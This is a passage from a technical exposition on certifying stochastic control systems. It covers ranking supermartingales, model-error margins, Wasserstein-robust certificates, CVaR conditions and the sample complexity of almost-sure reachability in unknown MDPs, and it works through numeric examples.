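With V = |x|, M = 1.2 and the target from −2.4 to 2.4, we have L = 1, Δ = 1.1 and ε = η = 0.1, and all the conditions hold. But from any state in S, a few large disturbances in the same direction can carry the state out of the target. The state always returns to S, and each time the chance of leaving the target is bounded away from zero, so it leaves infinitely often. It spends roughly a quarter of its time outside. A second theorem in the paper nevertheless gives a finite bound on the expected total number of steps outside, which is 805 for a start at 0.

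The conditions prove that the state returns to S almost surely after every departure. To prove that it eventually stays in the target, one can also require that V not rise on average anywhere, including inside the target. The telescoping argument then applies at every step, and the expected total number of steps outside A is at most V(x₀)/ε. Ansaripour and colleagues mention an earlier certificate of this kind for randomised programs, but they reject it because a grid check can only confirm a strict decrease, and V cannot strictly decrease at its minimum.

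That minimum also makes the invariance assumption hard to avoid. V cannot fall below its minimum, so if it does not rise on average from a state where it is smallest, it almost surely does not rise at all. The states that minimise V therefore form a set that the system almost surely never leaves. This set must exist, but the engineer need not know it in advance.

If the noise is bounded, reaching the target and staying in it can be proved separately. An RSM proves that the state reaches a smaller set inside the target, and a worst-case check over all disturbances proves that it never leaves that set. The triangular noise in the experiments of Ansaripour and colleagues is bounded, so this check could in principle complete their certificates. Their loop learned a policy and V in 3,660 seconds for the linear system and 2,619 seconds for the pendulum, each on a grid of about 4 million cells.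 The targets were large, covering 97 and 98 per cent of the state space.

### Adding model error to the noise

All these certificates assume a known model. Now let F̂(x, w) be the closed loop on the model and F(x, w) the real one, and suppose that they differ by at most e for every disturbance. The transfer inequality holds for each w separately, so it also holds on average:

E[V(F(x, w))] ≤ E[V(F̂(x, w))] + Le ≤ V(x) − (ε − Le).

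Suppose V is a ranking supermartingale (RSM) for the model, so that its expected value falls by at least ε per step outside the target. If V has Lipschitz constant L and the model predicts the next state to within e, then V is also an RSM for the real system when ε > Le, and the expected time to reach the target from x₀ is at most V(x₀)/(ε − Le) steps. With V(x₀) = 10, ε = 0.1 and Le = 0.04, model error raises this bound from 100 to about 167 steps. It also raises the bound on the probability of needing 1,000 or more steps from 10 to 17 per cent.

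Model error can also make the state leave a set after reaching it. In the running example with |d(x)| ≤ 0.04, a state at 0.2 can move to 0.1 + 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.24, so the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 is no longer forward invariant, but the interval from −0.28 to 0.28 is. The state therefore reaches the smaller interval almost surely and then remains in the larger one. More data can shrink the bound of 0.28 towards 0.2, but not below it, because the remaining 0.2 comes from the noise.

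If the bound e comes from data, it holds only on the confidence event. The complete claim then has two layers:

With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the system reaches the target and stays there with probability 1 over the disturbances.

As before, the risk δ comes from the data and arises once, not again in each run. The total risk for one future run is at most δ plus the risk from the disturbances. With δ = 0.01 in the example above, the chance that a run needs 1,000 steps or more is at most 1 + 17 = 18 per cent.

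The noise affects both layers, because it also disturbs the measurements the engineer uses to estimate d. The Gaussian process bound allows normally distributed noise, since it only requires the noise to be sub-Gaussian. But such noise makes the second layer's claim false for any bounded target, because the state cannot stay in the target forever.

### An unknown noise distribution

The engineer may also know the disturbances only through samples. A *distributionally robust* certificate requires the decrease to hold for every distribution in an *ambiguity set* around the samples. This set often contains all distributions within a *Wasserstein distance* r of the samples. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other.

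If V(F̂(x, w)) changes by at most L_w per unit of w, moving the probability by r on average changes the expectation by at most L_w r. The certificate then needs

ε > Le + L_w r.

In the running example, L_w = 1. If r = 0.03, the remaining decrease is 0.1 − 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.03, and the bound on the expected time rises to about 333 steps.

When the disturbance w is a single number between −0.1 and 0.1, 118 independent samples are enough to guarantee r ≤ 0.03 with 99 per cent confidence. This follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the largest gap between the true and observed cumulative distributions. The guarantee concerns only the distribution of w, so it holds for all states, policies and functions V at once. When w is six-dimensional, halving r takes about 64 times as many samples.

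A small Wasserstein distance does not limit the largest disturbance. A disturbance of size 10 with a probability of 0.0001 moves the distribution by only about 0.001, so it barely affects the expected decrease in the Lyapunov function, but it repeatedly pushes the state out of the target set. To prove that the state stays in the set, the engineer still needs a hard limit on the disturbance, for instance from the physics of the machine.

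Long and colleagues apply the idea to uncertain parameters instead of fresh disturbances. Their system in continuous time is

x' = f(x, u) + W(x, u)ξ,

where each column of the matrix W describes the effect of one parameter, and the vector ξ contains the parameters' unknown values. They assume that W vanishes at the origin when no action is applied, so the origin remains an equilibrium for every ξ.

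Long and colleagues build their condition on the *conditional value-at-risk*, the average over the worst outcomes. Suppose V changes at the rate −1 for 95 of 100 equally likely parameter values and at the rate +10 for the other five. V falls with 95 per cent probability, which would satisfy a 90 per cent requirement. But the average over the worst ten values is (5 × 10 − 5 × 1)/10 = 4.5, so the stricter condition fails. This condition accounts for how fast V rises as well as how often, and it leads to convex constraints that are easier to train with. They report that in two simulated control problems their policies stabilised the system even when the parameters came from a different distribution than the samples.

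### How many samples a certificate needs

*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies the two-layer claim for systems with finitely many states and unknown transition probabilities. Such a system has an RSM exactly when every state reaches the target almost surely. The expected time to reach the target is then an RSM, and it falls by exactly 1 per step on average.

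Their first result is that no number of samples that depends only on δ and the numbers of states and actions is always enough, either to learn an RSM or to check a given one. The only way into the target may be a transition whose probability q is arbitrarily small. Until the engineer has seen that transition, the data look the same as for a system that never reaches the target. Seeing it with 99 per cent confidence takes about 4,600 samples if q is 0.001, and 4.6 million if q is a millionth.

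This result applies when the number of samples is fixed in advance. An engineer could also keep sampling until a certificate passes, dividing δ among the attempts to keep the error bound valid, but could not know beforehand how long that would take.

The obstacle disappears if the engineer knows a lower bound p_min on every nonzero transition probability. Akshay and colleagues then estimate the transition probabilities, compute the expected time V on the estimated model, and prove that V is an RSM for the real system if the estimate is accurate enough. The reasoning resembles the transfer inequality. If the estimate misplaces at most a fraction η of the probability at each state, the expected value of V changes by at most η times its largest value, V_max. On the estimated model, V falls by 1 per step in expectation, so η must be below 1/V_max. If the longest expected time is 100 steps, the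 estimate must misplace less than 1 per cent of the probability at each state.

In the experiments, this kind of condition was conservative, and the learned certificate often remained valid on the real system even when the condition failed. Like a Lipschitz constant or a norm bound, p_min cannot be confirmed with finite data. A transition observed far less often than p_min allows is evidence against the bound, but an even rarer transition may exist that has not yet occurred.
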